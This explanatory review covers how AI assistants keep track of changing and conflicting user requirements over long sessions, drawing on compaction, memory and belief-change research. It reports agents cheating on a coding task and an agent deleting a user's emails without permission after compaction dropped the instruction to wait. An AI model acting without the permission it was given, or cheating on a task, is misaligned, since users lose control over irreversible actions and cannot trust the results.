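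Losses can also build up over repeated compactions. Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the opening message. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Some of this rise may come from the mix of models, since those that compact most often supply most of the later summaries. The average number of missing rules ranged from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, even though the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

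The agents' scores barely reflected these losses. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting much more often had no measurable effect on task performance. The missing rules also didn't explain the cheating in these runs, because it started before the first compaction.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly that a lost instruction can change what an agent does. The researchers asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30. This happened in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction and two of the 25 where the summary had kept it. When the user repeated the instruction right after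 compaction, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 sessions.

Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 such instructions into long conversations and found that the summaries kept 17% on average, with instructions about how to reach an answer kept least often. Most of the summarisers were open models, and many of the conversations were joined together from separate chats on similar topics, so an instruction from the start may have had little bearing on what followed. The 81% from real coding sessions is probably closer to what a user of a leading coding agent would see. Still, when Wang and colleagues tested 126 instructions that occurred naturally in coding tasks, no summariser kept more than 28.6%.

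Summaries lose more instructions as histories get longer. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that four models wrote summaries of about the same length however much text they had to summarise, so a longer history had to fit into the same space. In one of the settings that Wang and colleagues tested, the best summariser kept about 90% of instructions from histories of 10,000 tokens, but only 36% from histories of 100,000.

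Users can make an instruction a little more likely to be retained if they repeat it, give it late in the conversation or mark it as important. With one summariser, saying that the instruction was important and applied for the rest of the session raised retention from 9.1% to 24.1%. Keeping the instructions in a separate list raised it above 90%.

### From recall to forgetting

Early tests of memory mostly checked whether a system could find a fact. LoCoMo (2024) has questions about long conversations that span many sessions. LongMemEval (2024) has 500 questions of six types, and each question has its own history, according to *Selective Forgetting* (2026). PrefEval (2025) tests whether a model follows a preference the user stated earlier. Models often stopped following it after only a few turns.

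These tests do little to measure how well a system handles changes. In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), Uddin, Shubham and colleagues counted how many updates or deletions a system had to take into account for each question. LoCoMo's questions involved none, and LongMemEval's involved at most two each. A system could do well on either test and still keep every requirement the grant writer ever gave, including those later changed or withdrawn. *MemUse* (2026) adds that nobody had checked whether scores on tests such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval predict how satisfied users are.

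Uddin and colleagues therefore built Memora, which simulates ten people's conversations with an assistant over a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly version averages 1,991 sessions and 1,171 changes to memory per person; 18% of the changes are updates and 19% are deletions. To answer the questions, the system must recall information, recommend something or reason from several facts, such as working out how much of a budget is left.

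The grading penalises outdated information as well as missing information. Let P be the share of required facts that the answer includes, and F the share of outdated facts that it correctly leaves out. If a question has n required facts and m outdated ones, the score is

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F)), where λ = m / (n + m).

Suppose the grant writer asks after session 5 for a list of the current requirements. A correct list includes three items (the 3,000-euro limit, the partner's fieldwork and the full results) and leaves out two old ones (the 2,000-euro limit and the survey), so λ = 2/5. A list with all three current items and the survey has P = 1 and F = 1/2, and scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A list of all five items still scores 0.6. The penalty is mild, so an answer can score fairly well and still include old requirements.

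The table shows scores out of 100 for the weekly version and then the quarterly one.

| System | Recall | Recommendations | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 71.8 → 40.8 | 35.0 → 35.0 | 2.0 → 5.0 |
| LangMem | 71.2 → 39.1 | 48.9 → 33.9 | 30.0 → 11.0 |
| Nemori | 65.1 → 33.8 | 52.8 → 41.7 | 18.7 → 6.5 |
| MemoryOS | 51.8 → 25.1 | 62.6 → 44.0 | 20.7 → 5.5 |
| MemoBase | 43.6 → 15.2 | 68.9 → 45.6 | 18.0 → 1.0 |
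| Mem0 | 40.4 → 19.9 | 52.6 → 38.5 | 16.0 → 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 without a memory system | 25.3 → 23.4 | 54.8 → 53.4 | 4.7 → 1.0 |

Every memory system became much worse at recalling information as the history grew, and the systems also used more outdated information. The average penalty for using outdated information, summed over the three kinds of question, rose from 18.2 points in the weekly version to 29.5 in the quarterly one. The penalty fell for models without a memory system, but only because the longer histories no longer fitted in their context windows, so they lost both old and current information.

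Uddin and colleagues examined 25 wrong recommendations by the best memory system and traced 16 to outdated information. Wrong answers to recall questions more often left out part of what the user had said. In one example, a project summary included the original objectives and deadlines but omitted the collaborators and risk assessment that the user had added later.

All six memory systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old, cheap model, to write their answers. A stronger model might do better with the same memory entries, especially on reasoning, so the scores are weak evidence about current products. The growing penalty for outdated material is more informative because the same model wrote the answers throughout.

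### When memory is worse than none

A memory full of outdated entries can do more harm than no memory at all. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TEPA* with a program that had to choose the right tool for each task. After a while, the tools that had worked stopped working and others took their place. The program could detect the change only from its failures.

Once the change was complete, a program with no memory succeeded 30.9% of the time, and one with an append-only memory, which never removes entries, only 21.0%. A system that withdrew entries after repeated failures succeeded 95.0% of the time. The results were almost the same when the tools worked on real files (29.8%, 20.3% and 95.0%).

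The explanation Zhou and colleagues give is simple. Let ξ be the chance that the memory returns an outdated entry, η the chance that the agent follows it, and b the benefit of the entries that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good when

ξη > b.

For instance, if an old entry turns up in 60% of tasks and the agent follows it half the time, it causes errors in 30% of tasks. If the correct entries prevent errors in only 20%, the agent would make fewer errors without the memory.

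The programs in this experiment followed fixed rules, so the result doesn't show how often a language model would trust an outdated entry. The setup also made the change unusually hard to learn. A memory that kept only the latest value stored only successes, and the program kept following the old entry to tools that failed, so this memory did no better than the append-only one. When Zhou and colleagues instead tested a language model and stated the new facts outright, keeping only the latest value worked as well as their own system. So when a user says "the limit is now 3,000", replacing the old value may be enough if the system recognises which entry to replace.

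### Whether memory improves collaboration

Recalling a requirement is useful only if it makes the work better. MultiSessionCollab, the benchmark by Mehri and colleagues, measures whether it does, using simulated users who work through 20 problems with an assistant, one per session. Each user has three preferences about how the assistant should help, such as short answers with the main points at the end. The assistant doesn't know them at first.

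The user keeps a draft answer that the assistant can't see, and adds to it only when a reply is helpful and follows the user's preferences. Otherwise, the user tells the assistant what it got wrong. The benchmark records whether the final draft is correct, how long the conversation was, and how often the user had to enforce a preference ("user effort").

After each session, an assistant with memory updates its notes with what it has learned about the user's preferences. It gets all the notes at the start of the next session, and another call to a language model picks out the relevant parts at each turn. Each assistant went through 10,000 sessions, with 100 users and five sets of problems in maths, logic, general knowledge and medicine. The table shows averages without and then with memory, before any special training.

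| Model | Correct drafts (%) | User effort | Conversation length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.78 → 46.38 | 2.98 → 1.96 | 15.96 → 14.53 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.35 → 45.47 | 3.00 → 2.65 | 15.42 → 14.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.04 → 35.51 | 2.63 → 2.11 | 15.65 → 14.91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.21 → 35.18 | 2.67 → 2.62 | 14.81 → 14.70 |

Memory saved users of Llama-3.3-70B about one correction per session, and most of the improvement came in the first five sessions. Mem0 helped the same model less, with 43.27% correct drafts and 2.19 corrections. Qwen-2.5-7B produced slightly fewer correct drafts with memory, apparently because its notes were poor, since memory helped once the model was trained to write better ones.

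The gains in correct drafts depend partly on the rules of the simulation. The simulated user ignores any reply in the wrong style, whereas a real user can still learn something from it, so following preferences probably matters more in the simulation than it would in practice. The benchmark shows that memory can save users from repeating themselves, but because the preferences never change, it doesn't test whether an assistant would stop following one that the user had dropped.

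Mehri and colleagues also had 19 people work with assistants for three sessions each, following preferences adopted for the study. By the third session, the median conversation about coding took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. For people who switched between writing, maths and coding, the medians were 4 turns with memory and 8 without. But participants in the mixed sessions found the personalisation less effective, and said remembered preferences worked less well than ones they restated.

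A preference that suits one kind of work may not suit another. Someone who likes short answers with key points when debugging may want full paragraphs in a grant application. In the simulated medical problems, gpt-oss-20b did worse with memory. User effort rose from 3.26 to 3.76, and correct drafts fell from 32.75% to 31.68%. A change of subject can't be the cause, because the notes and the new problems came from the same field.

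ChatGPT's project-only memory limits this kind of spillover by letting chats in a project refer only to other chats in the same project. It would keep a preference from a debugging session out of the grant application, but it wouldn't remove the 2,000-euro limit, which came from the project itself.

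## What to do when two requirements conflict

Suppose every memory feature works perfectly, and session 10 of the grant application opens with all the active requirements in view. The assistant may still be unable to meet them all. What it should do then depends on the kind of conflict:

- In a plain contradiction, no result can meet both requirements. The application can't be entirely in English and entirely in French.
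- Some requirements clash only in certain circumstances. The user can have a two-page application that reports every pilot result if there are few enough results.
- A temporary exception suspends a standing rule. A user who always wants formal English might ask for one joke in the covering email.
- Different people can want different things, as when a co-applicant asks for a third page.

A direct contradiction between two messages from the same person is often the easiest conflict to handle, because the user has usually replaced one requirement with the other.

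### Requirements that clash only in some circumstances

Requirements engineers, who work out what a planned system has to do, studied this problem long before language models. *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998) introduced the term "divergence" for a common, weaker form of conflict in which goals are compatible until a particular circumstance arises.

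*Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* (Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, 2016) illustrates a conflict between requirements with a pump in a mine. The pump should run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane. The two goals conflict only when the water is high and methane is present, a circumstance called the boundary condition. Checking only whether both goals can ever hold together would miss this conflict, because the water might never rise.

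In their definition, Dom stands for the known facts about the world. The goals G₁, …, Gₙ diverge if there is a boundary condition B such that

- {Dom, B, G₁, …, Gₙ} ⊨ false, so all the goals together lead to a contradiction when B holds;
- {Dom, B, every goal except Gᵢ} ⊭ false for each i, so leaving out any one goal removes the contradiction;
- B ≠ ¬(G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ), so B says more than that the goals aren't all met.

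Without the last line, every set of goals would have a boundary condition of a useless kind.

In the grant application, G₁ is the two-page limit and G₂ is the requirement to report every result. Suppose the other sections fill a page and a half, leaving room for a table of 25 results. Then B is "the pilot study has more than 25 results". With 40 results, no application can meet both goals. The assistant could still meet G₁ alone by leaving out 15 results, or G₂ alone by letting the table run onto a third page.

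With B written down, the assistant knows what to find out. If the pilot study produced 18 results, the requirements don't conflict and there is no reason to bother the user. If the study is still running, the conflict may appear in a later session even without a new instruction from the user.

Comparing requirements two at a time can miss a conflict. Nuseibeh, Easterbrook and Russo show this with a small example in logic in *Making Inconsistency Respectable in Software Development*. The grant application has the same problem if the funder sets a minimum font size. In tiny print, all 40 results fit into half a page, so the page limit and the full results are compatible. Each is also compatible with the minimum font size, but the three together are impossible. Twenty requirements make 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three, so an assistant would do better to check the whole draft against the whole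 list.

Once the assistant has found the conflict, it helps to know why the user wanted each thing. In *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde observes that broader goals change less often than the requirements that serve them. Perhaps reviewers suspected last year that the applicants had hidden their bad results. If so, a short table with a link to the complete data might satisfy everyone. But if the funder's rules require every result in the application itself, a link won't be enough.

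### Living with a conflict for a while

Nuseibeh and colleagues define inconsistency as any case where a set of descriptions breaks a relationship that should hold between them. For the grant, the relationship is that the required content must fit the permitted length. When developers detect a break, they locate it, trace its cause and classify it. Here the break is in the results table, and the cause is the limit the user added in session 9. The assistant also needs to know whether the user or the funder set that limit, since the user can relax only their own.

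Then someone has to choose how to handle it. The paper describes five options.

| Option | What it could mean for the 40 results |
|---|---|
| Resolve | The user chooses 25 results to keep, or gives up the page limit |
| Defer | The assistant keeps both requirements, marks the table as too long, and raises it again when the pilot study ends |
| Ameliorate | Abbreviations make room for 32 results, which leaves eight to deal with |
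| Circumvent | The funder turns out not to count appendices, so the supposed conflict was a mistake about the rule |
| Ignore | The user accepts that one result, which merely repeats another, will be missing |

Resolving the conflict at once is often the wrong choice. If the analysis of the pilot study isn't finished, the user would be choosing 15 results to drop before knowing which ones matter. Nuseibeh and colleagues wasted effort in a similar way at NASA. They were still checking a formal model of part of the space station's requirements when those requirements were rewritten so heavily that the checks no longer applied.

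Researchers studying a deep-space probe found that a backup computer would switch itself off slightly too early to repeat a critical step. The early shutoff would matter only if the command sequences didn't end with a pause, and nobody had written those sequences yet. The researchers recommended leaving the problem alone until the sequences were written, and recorded that someone had to come back to it.

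Tolerating a conflict without such a note is dangerous. The engineers of the Ariane 4 rocket had turned off some of its error handling to save memory, after correctly concluding that a particular number would never grow too large. Ariane 5 reused the software on a different trajectory, but nobody repeated the analysis, and the number overflowed. An assistant runs a similar risk at the end of every session, because the next session may start with the draft but not the warning. An explicit record of requirements can preserve the warning.

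*Using ViewPoints for Inconsistency Management* (Easterbrook and Nuseibeh, 1996) points out that a resolved inconsistency may not stay resolved as a specification evolves. For example, the user might agree on 25 results in session 9 and receive five more in session 11.

This evidence comes from case studies by people who favor the approach, so it shows that deferring can be sensible, but not how often it is. Their central claim, that undetected inconsistencies cause the most trouble, applies directly to AI assistants. If an assistant cuts 15 results to produce a two-page application and doesn't tell the user, it turns a conflict the user could have managed into silent intent drift.

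### "I misspoke" and "I changed my mind"

When a user replaces a requirement, the assistant also has to decide what to do about work it has already done. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, draw a distinction from logic that helps here. People revise their beliefs when they learn more about a world that hasn't changed, and update them when the world has changed.

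*Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) retells an example that shows how updating beliefs differs from revising them. You look into a dim room and can see that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. A robot then goes in with orders to put the book on the floor if it's on the table. Afterwards, you know that the book isn't on the table. If you revised your beliefs, you would rule out the possibility that the book had been there and conclude that the magazine is on the table. That would be correct if a friend with better eyesight had told you the object wasn't a book. But the robot may have just moved the book and left the table empty. An update therefore changes each possibility separately: if the book was on the table, the table is now empty, and if the magazine was there, it still is.

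The same mistake could make a budget wrong. Suppose the user has said that the university will pay for either travel or printing, but not both. If the user later says "It turns out the university isn't paying for printing," the assistant can conclude that the university is paying for travel and take travel out of the budget. If the user instead says "The university has stopped paying for printing," the assistant can't conclude this, because the university may now be paying for neither.

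A user might say "I misspoke, the limit was always 3,000 euros" or "I've changed my mind, let's go up to 3,000 euros". The next draft should use 3,000 in both cases, but the two statements have different implications for everything else that used the old figure.

If the user misspoke when giving the 2,000-euro limit, the figure was wrong from the start, and an email that gave it to the partner needs a correction. Conclusions based on the figure are doubtful too. For example, if the assistant chose the application form for small grants because of the limit, it may have chosen the wrong form.

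If the user changed their mind, the email was true when they sent it. The partner may need to hear about the new limit, but minutes of an earlier meeting that mention 2,000 euros should stay as they are. The limit in session 2 was 2,000 euros if the user later changed their mind, but 3,000 if they misspoke.

Users often just say "make it 3,000", which could mean either. The assistant can correct the draft without knowing which they meant, and needs to find out only if something beyond the draft depends on it.

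*A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) argues that Katsuno and Mendelzon's account of updating makes several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. Aravanis shows that their rules still allow some procedures in which the magazine jumps onto the table, and proposes an extra rule that new information should leave unrelated matters alone. An assistant needs this rule too, because a new budget limit is no reason to change the tone of the introduction.

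Both revising and updating also take the new information as true. For a user's messages, the equivalent assumption is that the latest instruction wins.

### When the latest instruction shouldn't win

The rule works for a simple replacement such as the new budget limit, but it fails when the latest message isn't an instruction. "At this rate we should ask for a million" is a joke. "Remember when I thought we could do all this for 2,000?" is the most recent mention of a budget, but it refers to the old figure. Mentions like this can mislead weaker models. Guo and colleagues found that a clearly outdated remark near the question made a small model return to the old value.

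A request to do something "just this once" doesn't replace a standing rule. If a user who wants formal emails asks for a joke in one of them, the next email should be formal again, even though the request for a joke came later than the rule. A memory feature that stores "likes jokes in emails" omits the fact that the request applied to only one email. But a user who makes the same exception four times in a row has probably changed the rule.

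Another hard case is a casual late request that seems to contradict a careful early one. For example, a user might write a paragraph in session 1 explaining that reviewers rejected their last application for leaving out negative results. In session 9, they write, "Can you tidy up the results and lose the boring ones?" Negative results often seem boring, so the request could cover them. But the user may have forgotten the earlier reasoning, or may never have meant to cut them. The assistant can tidy the results, keep the negative ones and explain why.

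Users can ask an AI in advance to resist their own later requests. If a user says "don't let me add a third page, however much I complain" and then complains in session 10, the earlier instruction was meant for that complaint.

A user's choices can contradict their words. Someone may ask for short, plain sentences and then rewrite every draft into long ones. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, measured how language models weigh the two kinds of evidence. Eight open models predicted the choices of 42 people who had played a game with AI agents. Each side could cooperate with or betray the other, and they could talk before every round. For rounds in which people had announced their decision, showing the models the conversation raised overall accuracy only from 73% to 74%. Accuracy rose from 76% to 95% when people kept their word, but fell from 65% to 17% when they broke it.

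The models also gave too much weight to announcements that didn't match past behavior. When people announced a choice they hadn't yet made in that game, they followed through 40% of the time. The models' estimates averaged 69% with the conversation and 13% without it.

People in this game could gain by misleading their opponent, which a grant writer has no reason to do, so we can infer little about collaborations from the rate of broken promises. The models were also fairly small and answered without reasoning first. Still, the result suggests that a model can give too much weight to what someone says about themselves. A model can also give too much weight to behavior. A user who accepts long sentences may just be tired of correcting them, so an assistant shouldn't drop a stated preference only because the user let a few drafts pass.

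### Other rules of precedence

Following the specific instruction over the general one resolves many conflicts where one is an exception to the other. If the user wants the application in English but asks for the partner's motto in French, the motto should be in French, whichever request came first. The rule fails when someone uses a general instruction to cancel specific ones. "Forget all the formatting I asked for and start again" is more general than an earlier request for blue headings, but it should still cancel that request.

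When two requirements conflict, whether the reason for a requirement still holds matters more than how carefully the user argued for it. Preferring the reasoned instruction to the casual one would protect the negative results, but it would be a mistake when the reason no longer applies. Suppose the user explained at length that the 2,000-euro limit came from the small-grant scheme, then switched schemes and wrote "make it 3,000". The AI should follow the short message, because the reason for the old limit is gone.

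A requirement from someone with more authority can also override a more recent one. If the funder allows two pages, a later request from the user for a third page doesn't change what the funder will accept. But this rule can fail if the assistant's information is wrong or out of date. The two-page limit, for example, might come from last year's guidelines. The rule also doesn't resolve conflicts between two people with equal authority.

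Before applying any of these rules, the assistant has to work out whether a message is an instruction, what it covers, how long it lasts and whose it is. Even then, if the requirements concern different things, as the page limit and the full results do, none of these rules is a good reason to discard one without telling the user.

### Several people in one project

If two applicants share a conversation, a rule that the latest instruction wins lets whoever typed last decide. Requirements engineers treat such disagreements as a matter for negotiation. Van Lamsweerde describes a process in which the people involved each state what they want, set out the conflicts and risks, and agree on common goals before the next round of work. An assistant can help with much of this by putting the two requests side by side or drafting a compromise, but it has no authority to choose between equal partners.

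Memory makes group work harder. Ding and colleagues argue that a stored item needs an authority (whatever permits it to influence an action) and a scope (the user, task, period or group it applies to). When there are two users, the entry "the user prefers three pages" has neither. It should record that the co-applicant asked for three pages for this application and that the lead applicant hasn't agreed.

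Scope also protects confidences. Ding and colleagues warn that private memories can leak to other users when a system doesn't enforce scope. If the co-applicant tells the assistant in a private chat that the fieldwork seems pointless, that remark shouldn't shape the shared draft. When someone leaves, as the partner did in session 7, the assistant should check whether anybody still wants what that person asked for, such as the partner's logo on the first page.

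### What OpenAI's rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the one with higher authority. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize system messages, then the developer who built the product, then the user, and last the output of tools such as web searches.

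This kind of authority concerns who may give the model orders, not who decides what a grant application must look like. If the assistant looks up the funder's guidelines on the web, they arrive as tool output and rank below everything the user says. This ranking makes sense as a defense against malicious web pages. But the user wants an application the funder will accept, so the assistant should still treat the two-page limit as binding on the document and tell the user if a later request would break it.

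All the grant writer's messages have the same authority level. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version resolves conflicts within a level by ranking explicit instructions above implicit ones, then later ones above earlier ones. This ranking gives the right answer in session 3, when the writer explicitly raised the budget limit. Applied mechanically in session 7, it would keep the departed partner in the work plan, because the assignment was explicit and the change was only implied. In session 9, it would put the page limit above the requirement for full results, though the writer never chose between them.

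OpenAI last announced an update to the Spec on August 18, 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises, which is relevant when a user asks for "the partner's timetable" after the partner has left. The main changes they describe don't concern how to prioritize conflicting instructions.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Spec, including when instructions conflict. A good score means that a model settles conflicts as OpenAI intends. Testing whether it settles them as the grant writer would want also requires cases like session 9, where the best response is to point out the conflict and let the user choose.

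## Keeping an explicit record of current requirements

To settle a conflict well, an assistant needs to know which requirements are active, who set them and why. In a long collaboration, these facts are scattered across many messages, and summaries omit some of them. An explicit record collects them in one list, which the assistant or the user updates when something changes. Software teams kept such records long before language models existed, and had trouble keeping them up to date.

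### How requirements change in software projects

Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell (2004), in *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle*, measure how much requirements change over a period with a simple ratio:

volatility = (additions + deletions + modifications) / total number of requirements.

The grant application starts with four requirements. Over ten sessions the user replaces one, withdraws one and adds one. That makes three changes to four original requirements, a volatility of 75%. The partner's departure doesn't count until somebody changes a requirement because of it, which would raise the volatility to 100%. The ratio weights every change equally, so a new font size counts as much as a new budget limit.

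The same paper follows one release of a large software product with about 180 developers. The team submitted 78 change requests, but the paper gives the period both as the whole 16-month project and as its last six months, so the average was between one and three a week. Requests rose sharply as the team finished writing and reviewing the requirements, and rose again around the end of the design review and during integration testing. The main causes were changes in what customers needed, changes in company policy, and the developers' growing understanding of the product. Some changes therefore came from people reading what they had written. A grant writer may likewise find out what they want when they see the first full draft.

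The company managed these requests through change control. It kept baselines, which are agreed versions of documents that people may alter only through a set procedure. Anyone on the project could fill in a form describing a change, the reason for it and its likely effects. A project manager sent the form to reviewers, engineers made the change if the reviewers approved it, and someone checked the result. But Nurmuliani and colleagues found that the forms gave too little information about the reasons for changes, that the analysis of effects was incomplete, and that people had to trace the affected parts by hand.

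When a grant writer says "make it 3,000", an assistant could follow the same steps in a few seconds, without asking the writer to fill in a form. It would take the list of requirements the writer last confirmed as its baseline, work out what the new limit affects, update the list and the draft, and check the draft against the list.

Tracing the affected parts is easier if someone has already recorded the links. *Model Traceability* (2006) quotes Gotel and Finkelstein's 1994 definition of requirements traceability: "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", both backward to its origins and forward into the work. For the 3,000-euro limit, the backward link leads to the user's message in session 3, and the forward links lead to the budget table and the work plan. Mucha, Kaufmann and Riehle (2024) reviewed 77 articles on backward links and note that these links have been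 studied much less than links to code and other later products. Backward links are easier for an AI assistant to record, because a requirement often originates in a message the assistant can quote word for word, as long as someone keeps the transcript.

Old requirements also pile up. Wnuk, Gorschek and Zahda surveyed 219 practitioners in 2011 for *Obsolete Software Requirements*. They concluded that requirements that no longer serve anyone are a significant problem in large projects, but that companies rarely have a process for handling them. They recruited people through personal contacts and online groups, so the sample may not represent the industry. One remedy they cite is to mark these requirements as obsolete and keep them in the database, where later projects can see them but can't select them. Marking the survey section as obsolete would also make sense, since it could stop an agent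 from restoring the section from an old draft.

### One entry in the record

An entry for the budget limit might look like this after session 3.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Total budget of at most 3,000 euros |
| Source | The user: "The budget limit is now 3,000 euros" |
| Date | Session 3, 12 March |
| Reason | None given |
| Scope | This application only, all costs |
| Status | Active. Replaces the 2,000-euro limit from session 1 |
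| Dependent work | Budget table, number of field trips, email that told the partner the limit |

The reason field stays empty because the user gave no reason. If the assistant filled it with a plausible guess ("moved to a larger grant scheme"), it might treat the guess as a fact five sessions later. Quoting the source lets the user or the assistant check whether the entry goes beyond what the user said. A quotation also helps when a requirement is hard to summarize, as with "make it sound confident, but not boastful", where the user's own words are probably the best entry.

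The scope field keeps the assistant from applying the limit to next year's application. The status field shows that the old figure no longer applies, so the record can keep it in case the user asks to go back to it. A record needs at least one more status besides active, superseded and withdrawn, for cases like the partner's fieldwork after session 7. The assistant could mark that entry "uncertain" and note the remark that caused the doubt.

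### Removing what followed from a requirement

Updating the budget entry doesn't fix the work plan, which still includes the single field trip the assistant chose under the old limit.

Jon Doyle described a general method for this problem in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). A program stores every belief with its justifications, which are the other beliefs that support it. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. The program keeps "out" beliefs so it can restore them later without repeating the reasoning.

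Suppose a field trip costs 900 euros and everything else in the grant costs 1,040. One trip brings the total to 1,940 euros and two trips bring it to 2,840. Three beliefs matter:

- A: the limit is 2,000 euros.
- B: a second trip is too expensive. (Justified by A and the costs.)
- C: the work plan has one trip. (Justified by B.)

**Step 1.** The user states the 2,000-euro limit. A is in, so B is in, and so is C.

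**Step 2.** The user raises the limit to 3,000 euros, so A goes out. The program follows the links forward from A. B had no justification without A, so B goes out, and then C does too. The number of trips is an open question again.

**Step 3.** Before the assistant revises the plan, the user mentions that the field site opens for only one week, which leaves time for one trip. C now has a reason unrelated to money, so it goes back in. If the user changes the limit again, B may change but C will stay in.

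So the method removes a conclusion only when it has lost all its support. If an assistant threw out the whole work plan whenever the budget changed, it would lose good work, but keeping the whole plan would make it drift from the user's current requirements.

Doyle's procedure also guards against beliefs that support only each other. When A goes out, the program sets aside everything that might depend on it and restores only what it can support without circular reasoning. Without this rule, an old draft could justify a 2,000-euro limit ("the draft plans for 2,000") while the limit justified the draft. Language models have no such safeguard when they read their own earlier answers, which may be one reason those answers mislead them.

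A justification can also depend on the absence of a belief. "The partner does the fieldwork" might hold only while "the partner has left" is out. Once the remark in session 7 puts the second belief in, the first goes out automatically. But this works only if something has already recorded that the fieldwork depends on the partner's presence, and then recognises that the remark means the partner has left. Doyle's program does neither of these things itself and follows links that another program supplies.

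### Whether models find the dependent parts

A language model can look for these links itself. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) tests how well models do this with a benchmark called RevPropBench. Each test starts with a structured file of 10, 50 or 100 elements, such as an invoice, a travel itinerary or a project schedule, that a user and an assistant have built through conversation. The user then asks for one local change, and the model has to edit everything that depends on it and nothing else. One language model wrote the conversations, another proposed the correct edits, and people reviewed and corrected them.

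Six models given both the file and the conversation made exactly the right edits in 68.3% to 93.0% of cases, with GPT-5.4-mini doing best. Most errors were edits that a model should have made but didn't.

Even a 93% success rate can still lead to errors in a long project. If every change were as hard as these and failures were independent, the chance of making ten changes without an error would be 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%. At 68.3%, it would be about 2%. These figures only illustrate how quickly small failure rates compound, since real changes vary in difficulty and a later edit may fix an earlier error.

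All six models did better with the conversation alone than with the file alone, and best with both. Qwen3.5-122B scored 86.7% with the conversation, 81.7% with the file and 90.3% with both. Some dependencies are evidently hard to recover from the finished file because only the conversation explains why one element follows from another. This supports recording dependencies before the conversation disappears, though Kikuta didn't test such a record.

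The effect of extra computation depended on how the models used it. When a model produced four sets of edits and then chose one, accuracy rose by 3.3 to 12.5 percentage points. Reflecting repeatedly on a single set raised accuracy less, by 0.5 to 8.2 points. Accepting only the edits that all five of a model's attempts agreed on lowered accuracy by 13.2 to 21.3 points, because it discards any correct edit that even one attempt missed.

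These were small or mid-sized models, and the benchmark includes only changes with a definite right answer. Changes are harder to carry through in prose. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) changes one fact in a synthetic scientific manuscript and checks whether models update the sentences that depend on it. In one manuscript, a dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80. A sentence that repeats "215" is easy to find, but the manuscript also describes the collection as "neither tiny nor sprawling", which no longer fits.

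Models fixed nearly all the sentences that repeated the number or its standard description. Where the text used a looser paraphrase, five systems fixed between 14.8% and 70.5% of the affected sentences. The best, a Claude Opus model, dropped to 55.5% when it had to write a plan before editing. A language model found such descriptions, whose wording depends on a number, in 74 of 199 recent papers about benchmarks and datasets. A grant application could easily contain a few, such as "our modest budget" or "a single visit will have to suffice".

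*Change-Aware Round-Trip Benchmarking of LLMs* (Dao, Bucaioni and Cicchetti, 2026) reports the same gap in software development, where models detect a change but fail to update the linked material coherently.

### StateForge

StateForge, from the IntentFlux study by Zhang and colleagues, combines a record of requirements with something like Doyle's rule. After each message from the user, a language model called the tracker updates the list of active requirements. The list separates what the user said from what the assistant concluded. When the user replaces or withdraws a requirement, the tracker removes it and the conclusions that came from it. After session 3 of the grant application, the tracker should delete both the 2,000-euro limit and "only one field trip is affordable".

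The software then inserts the updated list between the old conversation and the user's newest message. This puts the current requirements close to where the answer begins and lets the software reuse its stored processing of the earlier conversation, which hasn't changed. A second tracker keeps the answer's formatting rules. A final check compares the finished answer with those rules and can make the model try again.

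Zhang and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3.5-122B on the 125 medium-level IntentFlux tasks. They also tested two existing systems that compress the conversation. Deep Agents keeps a rolling summary, and OpenHarness compacts the history in two phases. In a second run, they compared StateForge with two kinds of recap. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the model had | Main run | Second run |
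|---|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.367 | |
| Deep Agents | 0.354 | |
| OpenHarness | 0.392 | |
| Generic recap | | 0.403 |
| Neutral recap | | 0.441 |
| StateForge without the final check | | 0.393 |
| StateForge | 0.467 | 0.428 |
| A perfect record | 0.549 | 0.551 |

In the main run, StateForge raised the score by 0.100 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.171). The two systems that compress the history scored about the same as the plain conversation, perhaps because a shorter history can still contain both the old and new values.

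The second run weakens the case for StateForge's particular design. The recaps used the same number of model calls and the same token budget as the full system, and the experiment did not show that they were worse. The neutral recap scored 0.013 higher than StateForge (interval −0.060 to 0.087) and the generic one 0.025 lower (−0.100 to 0.048). The intervals are wide enough that either approach could have a modest advantage. So far, there is evidence that StateForge beats no help, but not that a structured list with removal of conclusions beats an ordinary recap with the same number of calls and token budget.

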